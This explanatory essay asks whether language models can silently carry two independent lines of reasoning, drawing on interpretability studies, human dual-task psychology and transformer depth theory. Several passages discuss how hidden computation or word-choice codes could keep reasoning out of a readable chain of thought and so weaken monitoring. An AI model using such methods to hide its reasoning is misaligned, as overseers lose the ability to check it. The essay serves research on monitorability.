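# Can a language model carry two independent lines of reasoning at once?

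## What would count as two lines of reasoning at once

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. Such models now solve problems that take many steps, and they usually write the steps out as they go. A line of reasoning is a series of steps, each using the result of the one before. People who attempt two demanding tasks at once usually slow down or make errors on at least one. It is less clear whether a language model has a similar limit, and whether it can work on one problem internally while writing about something else.

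*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a very small version of this, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried on their model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told it to copy out the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on evaluating 3² − 2. The model wrote the sentence and nothing about arithmetic, but partway through the word "crookedly", a readout of its internal state listed "nine" and then "seven". Copying is the main task here, the one whose result appears in the text. The arithmetic is a silent task, which the model works on without writing about it until someone asks for the answer. Whether these count as two lines of reasoning at once depends on what "at once" can mean inside a language model.

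### How the model gets from one word to the next

The software first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. "Crookedly" becomes several tokens, including "ook" and "edly". Each token is converted into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the network passes these lists through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* describes how the final layer's output gives the likely next token from the whole vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model), and how the program then adds that token to the text and runs the network again. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one next token. If Claude does the arithmetic while copying, it does so during forward passes that must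 each also produce the next token of the sentence.

Almost all current language models use a network design called the transformer. At each token position, a transformer keeps a long vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but which every layer reads from and adds its result to. In the early layers the vector encodes little more than the current token, and by the last layer it holds the prediction of the next one. Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, information stays there until a later layer removes it. In large models the vector can have tens of thousands of dimensions, so layers can store different information along different directions. It can hold "the next token is *edly*" and "the intermediate value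 is nine" at the same time.

Each layer has two parts. One processes each position separately. The other, attention, moves information between positions through many parallel attention heads. Each head computes a query vector from the current position and compares it with key vectors from that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches, the more the head takes from that position's value, the vector that carries the content. Keys and values for earlier positions do not change when new text arrives, so the software stores them in the key-value cache. At "ook" the model can therefore draw on both the sentence it is copying and whatever it stored while reading "3² − 2".

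In this design, a head in a given layer has access only to what earlier positions held on entering that layer, not to what they held in higher layers. A result that forms near the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only as a written token. The number of layers therefore limits the serial depth of silent work, meaning the number of steps that can follow one another before a result must be written as text and fed back in as input. Adding positions makes room for more parallel work but does not allow more steps in sequence. Models can get around this limit by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in text before the answer, because each written token re-enters at the bottom layer. Claude can't do this in the painting case because the tokens it writes belong to a fixed sentence.

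Developers and auditors supervise models partly by reading their chain of thought, assuming that the important reasoning appears there. If a model can carry on a second line of reasoning that doesn't show in the text, a harmless-looking transcript is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't also reasoning about something else.

### Where a second line could run

A second line of reasoning could run alongside the first within a single forward pass. Attention heads in the same layer work independently, and Elhage and colleagues point out that each typically handles a subspace of only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to separate parts of the residual stream and never interact. The architecture allows one set of components to prepare the next word of a sentence while another computes the square of three.

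Alternatively, the second line could spread over the positions of unrelated text. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied a simple version of this using filler tokens, text that carries no information about the problem and stands between the question and the answer. One question was the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon (74 + 6), followed by a row of dots and then the slot for the answer. Across many such questions, the internal state of DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model, encoded the first number most strongly at the first few dots and the second number at later ones. When the model got the answer right, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer slot. Adding the dots also cut the share of the answer position's attention that went directly to the question from as much as 15.8 percent to 3 or 4 percent at the same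 layer. The answer position instead attended to the dots, which had attended to the question. This experiment has only one line of reasoning, because the dots don't involve a main task. But if a sentence about a painting replaced the dots, a silent task spread over that text would look like the same relay.

The last place a second line of reasoning could occur is the text itself. A model could choose one synonym over another to record a result, then read the record back later. Such a code would avoid the limit on serial depth, because the words are fed back into the network as input. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) distinguishes this from computation that stays in the internal state. It cites earlier work by Roger and Greenblatt, who trained models to encode reasoning steps in ways that readers of the text do not notice. A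 supervisor can disrupt a code by paraphrasing the text, but paraphrasing does not affect computation that stays in the internal state. One reason exact copying makes a clean main task is that it leaves the model no choice of words with which to encode results.

### Four conditions

Many published examples resemble two lines of reasoning without being that. Four conditions help to sort them: concurrency, independence, concealment and persistence.

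Two lines of reasoning are concurrent if both advance in the same stretch of processing, and the natural stretch to use is a single forward pass. A model that alternates between them from one pass to the next is switching rapidly, much as a computer with a single processor seems to run two programs together by giving each a few milliseconds in turn. Anthropic's researchers saw something like this when they gave Claude two silent tasks during the copying, one about citrus fruits and the other the same sum. In their example, fruit words surfaced at "ook" and the answer to the sum at "on". Both tasks advanced over the sentence, but only one showed at any one token.

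The main task cannot take turns in this way, because every pass has to produce the next token. Any silent work done during the copying therefore runs at the same time as it, but the work may not happen during the copying. Claude could solve 3² − 2 while reading the instruction, before it writes a word, or wait until someone asks for the answer, so a right answer at the end doesn't show when the work was done. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar side task, in which the prompt tells the model to compute 34 × 26 in its head, show none of the working, and report the product in a field at the end of its output. A model that ignored the multiplication until it reached that field could do as well as one that had worked on it throughout.

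Two lines of reasoning are independent if neither uses the other's results. Completing the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" takes two steps, which a model can do without writing them out, but they form a single line of reasoning because the second step uses the result of the first. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced these steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Internal features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these together with features for "capital" lead to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model wrote "Sacramento".

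The same experiment offers a test for independence. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, while suppressing the "capital" features weakened those and largely left the Texas features alone. So two parts of a computation can be independent until they join. To count as two lines of reasoning, they must never join, so intervening on one should change its answer and leave the other answer unchanged.

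However, two lines of reasoning can be independent even if they share components. In *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, small transformers learned sequences generated by several unrelated hidden factors. The networks kept the factors in perpendicular directions of the residual stream, but the attention circuits that updated them did not have to be divided by factor. So finding one head that contributes to both tasks would not show that the tasks had merged.

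Concealment means that the text does not reveal the second line of reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues similarly define "invisible reasoning" as consequential computation in a model's internal representations that leaves no interpretable trace in its output. The painting case meets this condition by construction, since the sentence reads the same whatever Claude computes. Planned rhymes do not quite meet it. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude represented the rhyme word "fight" internally before starting the next line, "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped in "light", the word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning". The plan affects the wording before the planned word arrives, so a careful reader might notice it.

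Reasoning can also be concealed without any intent to hide it. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it had used quite different steps. Computation that doesn't appear in the text may still be visible to someone with access to the network. Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values of the computations over filler tokens in 82 to 94 percent of cases, using only the network's internal states.

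Persistence, the last of the four, means that the second line of reasoning continues from token to token. A forward pass leaves behind its written token and its entries in the key-value cache. If the written token carries no information about the silent task, any progress on that task must be stored in the cache, or the model has to start over at each token. Better accuracy with filler does not prove that the cache holds such progress. In one of their settings, multiplication without worked examples in the prompt, Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler positions from attending to anything before them. Those positions could not work on the question because they had no access to it, yet the model still did better with filler than without it.

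Brauer and colleagues got closer by transplanting the cache. They took 500 pairs of questions that asked for the same addition to two different facts, ran the model on both, and moved the stored keys and values for only the filler positions from one run (the donor) into the other. With 100 filler dots, the donor question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of next tokens, and in 13 percent of pairs the model gave that answer. The stored entries therefore carry question-specific content that the model uses to answer, though with a swap rate of 13 percent, a good part of the computation happens elsewhere.

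### Work that is of no use yet

For a silent task to persist, forward passes must compute something that does not help predict the next token. It is not obvious why a network trained to predict the next token would learn to do this.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe two possibilities. Under pre-caching, the network computes features at one position that are irrelevant there but useful at later ones. Under breadcrumbs, the features most useful for the present token happen to be the ones later tokens need, and no separate preparation takes place. Pre-caching is possible because the prediction error at position *j* depends on what the network did at every earlier position *i*. Training adjusts the weights on the sum of these effects, and the cross-position terms (*i* < *j*) favour preparation. Wu and colleagues removed the cross-position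 terms, which they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the network became.

Their clearest result comes from an artificial task. The input is a series of random numbers *x*. The correct output at each position is the sum of sin(10*x*) over the ten preceding numbers with probability *p*, and the current number otherwise. Computing sin(10*x*) for the current number doesn't help at that position but may help at the next ten. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to compute it anyway. Even at *p* = 0.01, when the result often goes unused, these transformers had a normalised error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic networks and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

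The results were different on natural language. Small models of the GPT-2 class lost little performance from myopic training, which supports breadcrumbs, but the drop grew with model size and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters and is tiny by present standards. Later results are mixed. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) finds that in Google's Gemma 2, pre-cached features contribute less to predicting tokens further ahead than features serving the immediate prediction do, which also supports breadcrumbs. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on path-finding puzzles carried considerable information about distant tokens before writing the first one, while on strings from an artificial grammar such information faded after the next few tokens. Whether a network prepares ahead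 seems to depend on whether its task requires it. All of these results concern preparation for the model's own later output, and a silent task on an unrelated subject would require more.

### Holding, computing, and weighing alternatives

Some silent tasks involve no reasoning. Besides the multiplication task, *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* lists one that requires silently remembering TIGER, RED and JULY and outputting them at the end. A person has to rehearse the words, but a transformer can retrieve them from the prompt with an attention head. Concentrating on citrus fruits while copying also involves no reasoning. The instruction changes Claude's internal state, but no step in that change depends on the result of an earlier one.

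Computing means producing something that the prompt does not contain. The product of 34 and 26 is 884, and neither that number nor any partial product appears in the question. To work out 3² − 2, the model must get 9 before it can subtract. Only a task of this kind can be a line of reasoning, and a model that can hold five items with no loss in performance may still be unable to run two computations at once. A third side task on the same list, counting how often "the" occurs, falls between holding and computing. The model could update a running total as it reads or count every occurrence in one pass of attention over the finished text, and the count alone isn't enough to determine which.

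A model may also consider several answers to one question, which is easy to mistake for two lines of reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked what other symptom to check. The model activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, and for diseases of the bile system. Before writing the second line of a couplet, which had to rhyme with "grab it", it activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit". Some models, trained to reason in hidden vectors instead of words, can even keep several branches of a search in one vector.

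Such alternatives share their evidence and their goal, and the model ends up using only one of them. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's suggestion changed from visual disturbances to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". Weakening one branch strengthened the other, so the branches are not independent. With two unrelated problems, the model has to produce both answers and keep track of which intermediate result belongs to which problem.

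### Why parallel circuits do not settle the matter

A transformer does many things at once, but that alone doesn't show that it can carry two independent lines of reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues call parallel mechanisms "the rule, not the exception" and found several pathways in almost every prompt they examined. For the question of which sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway runs from his name to basketball, and another responds to the word "sport" by favouring sports in general. They gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so there are probably more pathways than they found.

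Parallel pathways alone are not enough, as the addition of 36 and 59 shows. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that determines its last digit exactly. Neither is visible in the text, but both are parts of the same calculation, and their results combine to give the answer, 95. Any layer of any transformer contains parallel pathways like these, including layers that only keep a sentence grammatical. If such pathways were sufficient, every forward pass would contain dozens of lines of reasoning, and the term would no longer distinguish anything.

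The painting case also falls short of the stricter standard, because copying isn't a chain of reasoning. Each copied word comes from the prompt and doesn't depend on a result the model has worked out, whereas squaring and then subtracting is a chain, though a very short one. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers deleted the part of Claude's internal state in which "nine" and "seven" had appeared, the model still wrote fluently and extracted facts from passages about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. Copying very likely belongs with the routine abilities that survived. If so, it hardly competed with the arithmetic, and the experiment pairs one short line of reasoning with a routine task. A test for two lines of reasoning needs a main task whose steps also depend on earlier results.

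## What dual-task experiments show about people

Psychologists study multitasking by giving people two tasks separately and then together. They call the resulting loss in speed or accuracy the dual-task cost. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994), a review of the evidence, showed that many pairs of tasks interfere badly in the laboratory, even when each takes less than a second and needs little thought. Most people notice no such loss when they talk while driving or read on an exercise bicycle. Pressing a key when a letter appears is much simpler than following a line of reasoning, but tasks this simple let researchers work out which part of the processing cannot overlap.

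### A delay that depends on the gap

In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and says whether it is high or low. Shortly afterwards a letter appears, and the person presses a key to identify it. The experimenter varies the gap between the tone and the letter (the stimulus onset asynchrony, or SOA) and times each response from the start of its own signal. The response time for the tone usually stays about the same at every gap, but the response to the letter gets slower as the gap shrinks, often by a few hundred milliseconds. Telford reported this slowing in 1931 and named it the psychological refractory period, by analogy with the brief pause after a neuron fires.

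Pashler lists experiments that found the slowing when people responded with a hand and the voice, the voice and a foot, or a hand and the eyes, and when one signal was heard and the other seen, so it doesn't come from a clash between two hands or two sounds. Surprise at the letter's arrival doesn't explain it either, because the slowing remains when the gap stays the same through a whole block of trials and nearly disappears when people hear the tone but don't have to respond to it.

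One explanation is a central bottleneck, a stage of processing that serves only one task at a time. Suppose each task has three stages: perceiving the signal, choosing the response and producing it. On this account, perception and production can overlap with any stage of the other task, but people can choose only one response at a time, and they choose the response to the tone before the response to the letter.

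Start the clock at the tone. The person has chosen the tone response at time A1 + B1. The letter appears at time SOA, so the person has recognised it by SOA + A2. Choosing the letter response has to wait for both of these moments, so it starts at the later of the two, and the key press follows after a further B2 + C2. Because the experimenter times this response from the letter and not from the tone, the gap has to come off again:

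RT2 = max(A1 + B1, SOA + A2) + B2 + C2 − SOA

As an example, perception might take 100 milliseconds, choice 200 and production 100 in both tasks. With a gap of 500 milliseconds, the tone choice ends at 300 and the person recognises the letter at 600, so there is no wait. RT2 is 600 + 300 − 500 = 400 milliseconds, the same as for the letter task alone. With a gap of 50 milliseconds, the person recognises the letter at 150 but cannot start choosing until 300, so RT2 is 300 + 300 − 50 = 550 milliseconds. At any gap under 200 milliseconds, shortening the gap by one millisecond lengthens RT2 by one millisecond, so a graph of RT2 against the gap has a slope of −1. Measured slopes are often close to −1.

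A slope alone doesn't show which stage forms the bottleneck. To find out, experimenters lengthen one stage and watch what happens to the letter response. In the example above, an extra 50 milliseconds would have these effects:

| Stage that takes 50 ms longer | Change in RT2 at a 50 ms gap | Change in RT2 at a 500 ms gap |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tone response (B1) | +50 ms | none |
| Producing the tone response (C1) | none | none |
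| Recognising the letter (A2) | none | +50 ms |
| Choosing the letter response (B2) | +50 ms | +50 ms |

The third row is the least obvious. Pashler compares the bottleneck to a bank with one teller, where a customer who is already waiting can fill in a deposit slip slowly without leaving any later. Similarly, in experiments, making the second signal fainter slowed the response less when the gap between signals was short. For the second row, Pashler and Christian had people answer the first signal with either one key press or three. The longer sequence took 489 milliseconds more to finish but delayed the other task's response by only 64 milliseconds. For the last row, McCann and Johnston scrambled the rule linking shapes to keys, which made choosing harder and added about 60 milliseconds to the response time, regardless of the gap.

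The same method shows that choosing a key is not the only mental step that has to wait. When the second task was to recall which word had been paired with another, less familiar pairs took longer by the same amount at every gap between the tasks, which means that memory retrieval is part of the bottleneck. Mentally rotating a character to see whether it is a mirror image also seems to be part of it. Searching a display for a green T is not, because people did this almost as accurately while choosing a response to a tone. Retrieving facts and transforming images are much closer to steps of reasoning than pressing a key is, so if these have to take turns, two lines of reasoning probably do as well.

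### A queue, a division or a precaution

Welford and Pashler treat the bottleneck as a fixed structural feature of the mind. Tombu and Jolicoeur propose instead that central processing is limited but divisible, so two choices can proceed together, each more slowly. In the example with a 50 millisecond gap, an even split would end the tone choice at 450 milliseconds instead of 300. The letter choice would still end at 500, as it does under a strict bottleneck, because the total amount of central work is the same. RT2 would therefore be 550 milliseconds under both accounts, but the tone response would take 550 milliseconds with an even split and 400 with a strict bottleneck.

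The tone response sometimes slows at short gaps, as sharing predicts. Sharing also predicts that a harder first choice will delay the first response more at short gaps, because the extra work gets only part of the capacity. At half speed, an extra 50 milliseconds of choosing would take 100. *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck* tested this by pairing a tone task with judgements about numbers. The first response slowed at short gaps, but when people judged the number first, the difficulty of that judgement had no larger effect at short gaps than at long ones.

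That result favours a queue, but not a completely strict one. Hommel found that the first response depends partly on whether it is compatible with the response the second task needs. *Two sources of task prioritization* takes this as a sign that people activate some information about the second response before they finish choosing the first.

Meyer and Kieras reject the fixed limit. In *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997), they modelled each task as a set of rules and argued that people can apply two sets at once. On their account, the delay is strategic, because people hold back the second response to be sure of following experimenters' usual instruction to give the first task priority. The delay should therefore disappear with practice and different instructions.

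Changing the instructions alone does not clearly produce that result. In *Dual-task interference with equal task emphasis* (2003), people who gave both tasks equal weight tended to make the two responses either together or far apart. A queue would produce responses that are far apart. Responses made together are harder to interpret, because a person can hold back a response that is ready.

### People who seem to escape the limit

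Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, gave two tasks equal priority and had people practice them. In one task, eight students heard one of three tones and said "one", "two" or "three". In the other, they saw a letter O in one of three positions and pressed the key under the matching finger. On dual-task trials, the tone and the letter came at the same moment. The students could respond in either order and earned money for fast, correct responses. In the second of five sessions, spoken responses took 725 milliseconds with both tasks and 604 with one. By the last session, after 2,064 trials on each task, spoken responses took 456 milliseconds with both tasks and 445 with one, and key presses took 283 and 279. Neither difference in the last session was statistically reliable.

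The researchers then gave the same students the usual instruction to put the tone task first. The delay returned, and errors on the key presses rose from 2.6 to 12 percent as the gap shrank. The tasks and the people had not changed, so at least part of the delay must depend on how people schedule their responses.

Defenders of the bottleneck can explain the near-zero slowdown with their own equation. If the key press is task 1, the tone is task 2, and both signals arrive together, the tone choice waits only when A1 + B1, the time taken to recognise the first signal and choose a key, is longer than A2, the time taken to recognise the tone. If both take 180 milliseconds, the tone choice starts just as the key choice ends, so there is no delay even though people make only one choice at a time. This is plausible because key presses were more than 150 milliseconds faster than spoken responses.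 Practice makes it more plausible by shortening the central stage, and may even automate a choice so that it no longer needs that stage.

Schumacher and colleagues therefore trained 11 new people with a scrambled rule for the keys, which made the two tasks about equally slow. After six sessions, five of the 11 were again almost as fast on dual-task trials, averaging 451 milliseconds, as on single-task trials in the same blocks, averaging 437. Four others still averaged 693 milliseconds on dual-task trials and 522 on single-task trials. The researchers attribute the difference between the groups to scheduling, which they call daring in the first group and cautious in the second. However, the four were also slower when they did only one task, so slower central stages could partly explain the difference. Also, even if the two tasks take equally long overall, the two choices may not happen at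 the same moment. The results make it hard to argue that everyone has a large, permanent delay, but they don't rule out a brief one in which one choice waits for the other.

*Skills of divided attention* (Spelke, Hirst and Neisser, 1976) used richer tasks and much more practice. Two people, Diane and John, practised reading short stories silently while writing down dictated words, for five hours a week over about 17 weeks. Their reading slowed sharply at first and neared normal speed after about four weeks. In six later test sessions, Diane averaged 331 words per minute with dictation and 329 without, and John about 477 and 491. John answered 86 percent of the comprehension questions with dictation and 96 percent without, but a stricter test some weeks later showed no loss. In that test, he recalled 90 percent of a story's ideas while writing and 88 percent while only reading.

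At first the participants took in little of what they wrote. They copied 20 vehicle names in a row without noticing the category, and they spontaneously recalled only 35 of several thousand dictated words. They seemed to be copying automatically. Once the researchers told them to look for patterns among the words, they noticed rhymes every time and categories nearly every time. Their reading suffered again and then recovered. With further practice they could write down a word's category instead of the word while still reading at normal speed and understanding what they read.

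The dictation ran at about ten words a minute, so Diane and John had roughly six seconds per word, plenty of time to switch between tasks. Hirst, Spelke and colleagues (1980), in *Dividing attention without alternation or automaticity*, argued that neither switching nor automatic writing explains the skill. In a later dispute over the word "automatic", *Limited capacity theories and the notion of automaticity* objected that Lucas and Bub's definition raises questions only systematic introspection could settle, a method psychologists had already tried and abandoned. Whoever is right, finding a word's category takes roughly one step, and the next word doesn't depend on the answer. Diane and John were following a story while making a series of separate judgements, which is impressive but falls short of two chains of reasoning.

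### Keeping two intermediate results

Tasks with intermediate results come closer to reasoning. Threaded cognition, a theory by Salvucci and Taatgen, treats each task as a thread. Several threads can be active together, but each mental resource, such as vision or memory retrieval, serves one thread at a time. The theory builds on ACT-R, a computer model of the mind. Byrne and Anderson (2001) had already shown that a version of ACT-R with serial central processing could reproduce results that Meyer and Kieras explained with parallel rules, so a good fit to reaction times does not show whether central processing is serial or parallel.

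Threaded cognition also predicts that a person can hold only one intermediate result at a time while reasoning. *The Problem State Bottleneck* (Borst, 2012) describes the problem state, a resource that stores the result needed for the next step. When someone solves 3*x* − 12 = 0, for example, it might hold 3*x* = 12. If another task needs the space, the old result moves to long-term memory. Getting it back takes the retrieval time, plus 200 milliseconds to restore the result and about 100 for the mental steps that start and finish the exchange. The person may also retrieve an out-of-date result and make an error.

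Borst had students alternate between a ten-column subtraction and a ten-letter typing task, entering one digit and then one letter. The easy subtraction required no borrowing. The hard version required six borrowings, so students had to remember whether one was pending. In the easy typing task, the letters appeared one by one. In the hard version, a whole word appeared and vanished after the first click, so students had to remember the word and their place in it.

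If general difficulty caused the interference, making either task hard would slow people down, and the two effects would roughly add. If the problem state holds only one result, there should be extra interference only when both tasks are hard. In a test of 13 students, typing responses were reliably slower only when both tasks were hard, and subtraction became slower and less accurate than the separate effects would predict, which fits the second explanation. In follow-up experiments, Borst found the same pattern after controlling for overall mental load and inner speech.

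Buwalda, Borst and colleagues, in *Evading a Multitasking Bottleneck*, added an on-screen mark showing whether a borrow was pending in the subtraction task, so students did not have to remember it. The extra interference between the tasks then had less effect on response times in both tasks and no longer affected subtraction accuracy, but typing accuracy did not improve. An intermediate result shown on the screen doesn't compete for space in memory. A written chain of thought may help a language model in the same way.

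These experiments test storage more than simultaneous thinking, because the students worked on one task at a time while remembering the other task's result. Still, anyone who carries on two lines of reasoning has to do at least this.

### Remembering letters while checking sums

Researchers disagree about whether storing and computing draw on the same resource. Doherty, Belletier and colleagues (2018), in *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory*, brought together supporters of three rival theories, who agreed on the experiments and registered their predictions in advance. People saw or heard a list of letters, spent ten seconds judging whether sums such as 3 + 5 = 8 were correct, and then recalled the letters in order. In the comparison conditions, they did only one of the two tasks. The researchers first found the longest list and the fastest series of sums that each person could handle with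 at least 80 percent accuracy, and used those levels throughout. Otherwise, the same load might be heavy for one person and light for another, which could hide the drop in performance from combining the tasks.

The multiple-component model gives memory and processing separate resources, so its supporters expected performance to drop little or not at all when people did both tasks at once. Supporters of time-based resource sharing expected performance to drop on both tasks, because attention used for sums cannot refresh fading memories. In the embedded-processes model, memory and processing share one limited focus of attention, and its supporters also initially predicted losses on both tasks.

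Memory for the letters clearly suffered in all four experiments, which involved 192 people. Measured in units of the typical difference between participants, the losses were 0.73, 1.21, 1.64 and 1.32; the researchers had agreed to call 0.8 large. Arithmetic suffered much less, with no loss when people had seen the letters and a loss of about 0.4 when they had heard them. No theory predicted the full pattern. Separate resources for the two tasks do not explain the forgetting, and one evenly shared resource does not explain why arithmetic suffered so little. Perhaps people focused on the sums, which were in front of them, and stopped trying to remember the letters. Scoring only the arithmetic would have shown little or no loss.

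The central dispute, over whether an all-or-none bottleneck or shared capacity explains the refractory period, is unresolved. *Visual-manual response selection produces dual-task interference in auditory-verbal memory encoding* (2026) still treats the two as competing explanations.

### Why a network might have such a limit

The human brain has billions of neurons working in parallel, so it is surprising that it ever has to handle tasks one at a time. Feng, Musslick, Cohen and colleagues have argued that this limit comes from how networks learn, not from a shortage of processing units.

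A network that receives a colour and a word, and can respond by voice or by key, has four possible tasks: name the colour, press a key for the colour, read the word aloud, and press a key for the word. The network could learn one internal representation of the colour and use it for both colour tasks, and do the same for the word. Sharing representations reduces the training it needs, because what it learns about colours while naming them also helps it press the right key.

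If the network has to name the colour and press a key for the word at the same time, each output receives a mixture of colour and word. The two tasks share neither an input nor an output, but the colour and word representations each feed both the voice and the keys. A network with separate internal representations for all four tasks would avoid the mixture, but it would have to learn each task from scratch.

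*Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017) simulated this with small networks that had 100 hidden units and a separate set of inputs that specified the task. The researchers trained the networks on single tasks and then switched on several task inputs at once. They fixed some connections so that tasks using the same part of the stimulus also used the same internal pattern. Because this overlap was built in, the simulations are good evidence about the effects of sharing, but not about how much sharing a network would learn by itself. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the same trade-off in deeper networks for image tasks. Whether those networks shared representations depended on whether they were trained on single tasks or on several together.

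A learner might be right to accept the limit on doing two tasks at once. In *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020) modelled an ideal agent that seeks to maximize reward and can learn either shared or separate representations. Under a wide range of conditions, the agent chose shared representations because they were faster to learn, even though separate ones would have yielded more reward in the long run.

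If this account is correct, adding processing units does not remove the limit unless training also separates the tasks. The account also predicts that two problems that use the same representations, such as two sums, should interfere with each other more than a sum and a geography question. Training is likely to make language models share representations, because one network has to predict text on every subject, and solving two unrelated problems in the same forward pass seldom helps predict ordinary text. But their internal vectors are much larger than those in these simulations, so they may have room to keep two similar computations separate.

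### What carries over to a language model

Researchers can make the same comparison between single and dual conditions in a language model by measuring its accuracy on each of two problems alone and then on both together. The difference is again a dual-task cost. As in Borst's design, they can vary whether each problem needs a stored intermediate result and look for an extra loss when both do. The precaution of Doherty and colleagues also applies. If a model always solves the problems alone with capacity to spare, researchers can learn little about its limits from perfect accuracy on the pair, and if they score only one of the two problems, they can miss the cost entirely.

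Reaction time does not carry over as a measure to language models. A forward pass goes through the same number of layers whether the next token is easy or hard, so the model cannot take longer to produce a difficult one. If two computations in one pass needed the same component, and that component existed in only a few layers, the computation that had to wait would run out of layers, and its result would be missing or wrong. A person in the same position would finish the second task late. A written chain of thought would give the model more computation, but the model would then no longer be doing the task silently.

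Interference between two tasks in a model that writes out no intermediate steps must therefore appear as errors or lower confidence in the right answer. Error rates are less informative than reaction times. In people, the delay in the second response grows by one millisecond for each millisecond taken off the gap between the two stimuli, from which psychologists can infer a queue without looking inside the brain. In a language model, a queue and an even division of capacity could produce the same number of wrong answers.

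## What theory and purpose-built models show to be possible

Researchers know a transformer's exact architecture, so they can prove some things about what it can do in parallel before running any tests. They can also build networks that handle several streams of work at once and measure how much accuracy drops as they add streams.

### Steps in sequence and steps side by side

Suppose a prompt contains five lists. The first pairs people with rooms, the second pairs rooms with animals, and so on. Each list has a red column and a blue column with different pairings. The question comes last and gives a starting person and the column to use in each list. To answer, a model has to look up the person in the first list, look up the result in the second, and continue through all five. These five steps form a chain because each lookup depends on the previous result.

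A transformer can do this in six layers. The first layer links the two halves of each entry, so the position holding "otter" also records the room and column that lead to it. In each of the next five layers, an attention head at the last position finds the entry that matches the current name and column, and copies the new name into the residual stream.

A second set of five lists, with its own starting person, adds a second chain of lookups. The residual stream can hold the second chain's current name in different directions from the first chain's, and a second head in each layer can do the second chain's lookup. Both chains still finish in six layers, but the network needs more heads and dimensions. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) uses a similar construction in its proofs. It places the weights of several small modules as separate blocks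 inside one large matrix and gives each block its own copy of the input, so a single wide layer can run them all.

A single chain through ten lists needs the same number of lookups, but after six layers the model has finished only five of them. The second head can't start the sixth lookup early, because it has to search for the name that the fifth produces. A very wide network could do the sixth lookup for every name that the fifth might produce and pick the right result later, but the number of cases grows quickly with each step it handles this way.

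Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a result of this kind for chains of *L* lookups over a prompt of *n* tokens. With *L* + 1 layers, the network's size only has to grow as a power of log *n*. With *L* layers, it has to grow as a power of *n* itself. More precisely, an *L*-layer network fails whenever

*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*))

where *H* is the number of heads, *d* the dimension of each head and *p* the number of bits per value. This was the first such proof for transformers with several layers that didn't depend on an unproven conjecture. The bound is extremely loose, however. For five layers the exponent is about one in a million, so even with a prompt of a million tokens the right-hand side is only about 1.00001, and every real network exceeds that. The theorem establishes that width is a poor substitute for depth as problems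 grow. It doesn't show that any existing model will fail at a particular chain.

Some problems with ten steps also need far fewer than ten layers. For example, ten numbers can be summed in four rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. An ordinary language model can't combine the chain of lists this way because the columns are given only in the question, which comes after the lists, and each position can read only earlier text. In an encoder, a transformer whose positions can read text on both sides, the positions holding the lists could use the column choices to combine the lists in pairs. Chen and colleagues show that an encoder needs only about log *L* layers for the same task. Repeating the whole problem in the prompt should give an ordinary model some of the same advantage, since positions in the second copy of the lists can read the first copy of the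 question.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures a model's depth by counting the elementary operations on the longest path from one readable token to the next. Each operation can combine at most two numbers, so adding four numbers counts as two steps. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, the paper calculates an upper limit of 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* operations, where *T* is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length of about 131,000 tokens, the limit is 11,662. Doubling the text doubles the number of positions that can work in parallel but adds only 20 operations to the limit. These are arithmetic operations, and a single lookup uses many of them, so the limit doesn't show how many steps of reasoning the model can do between readable tokens.

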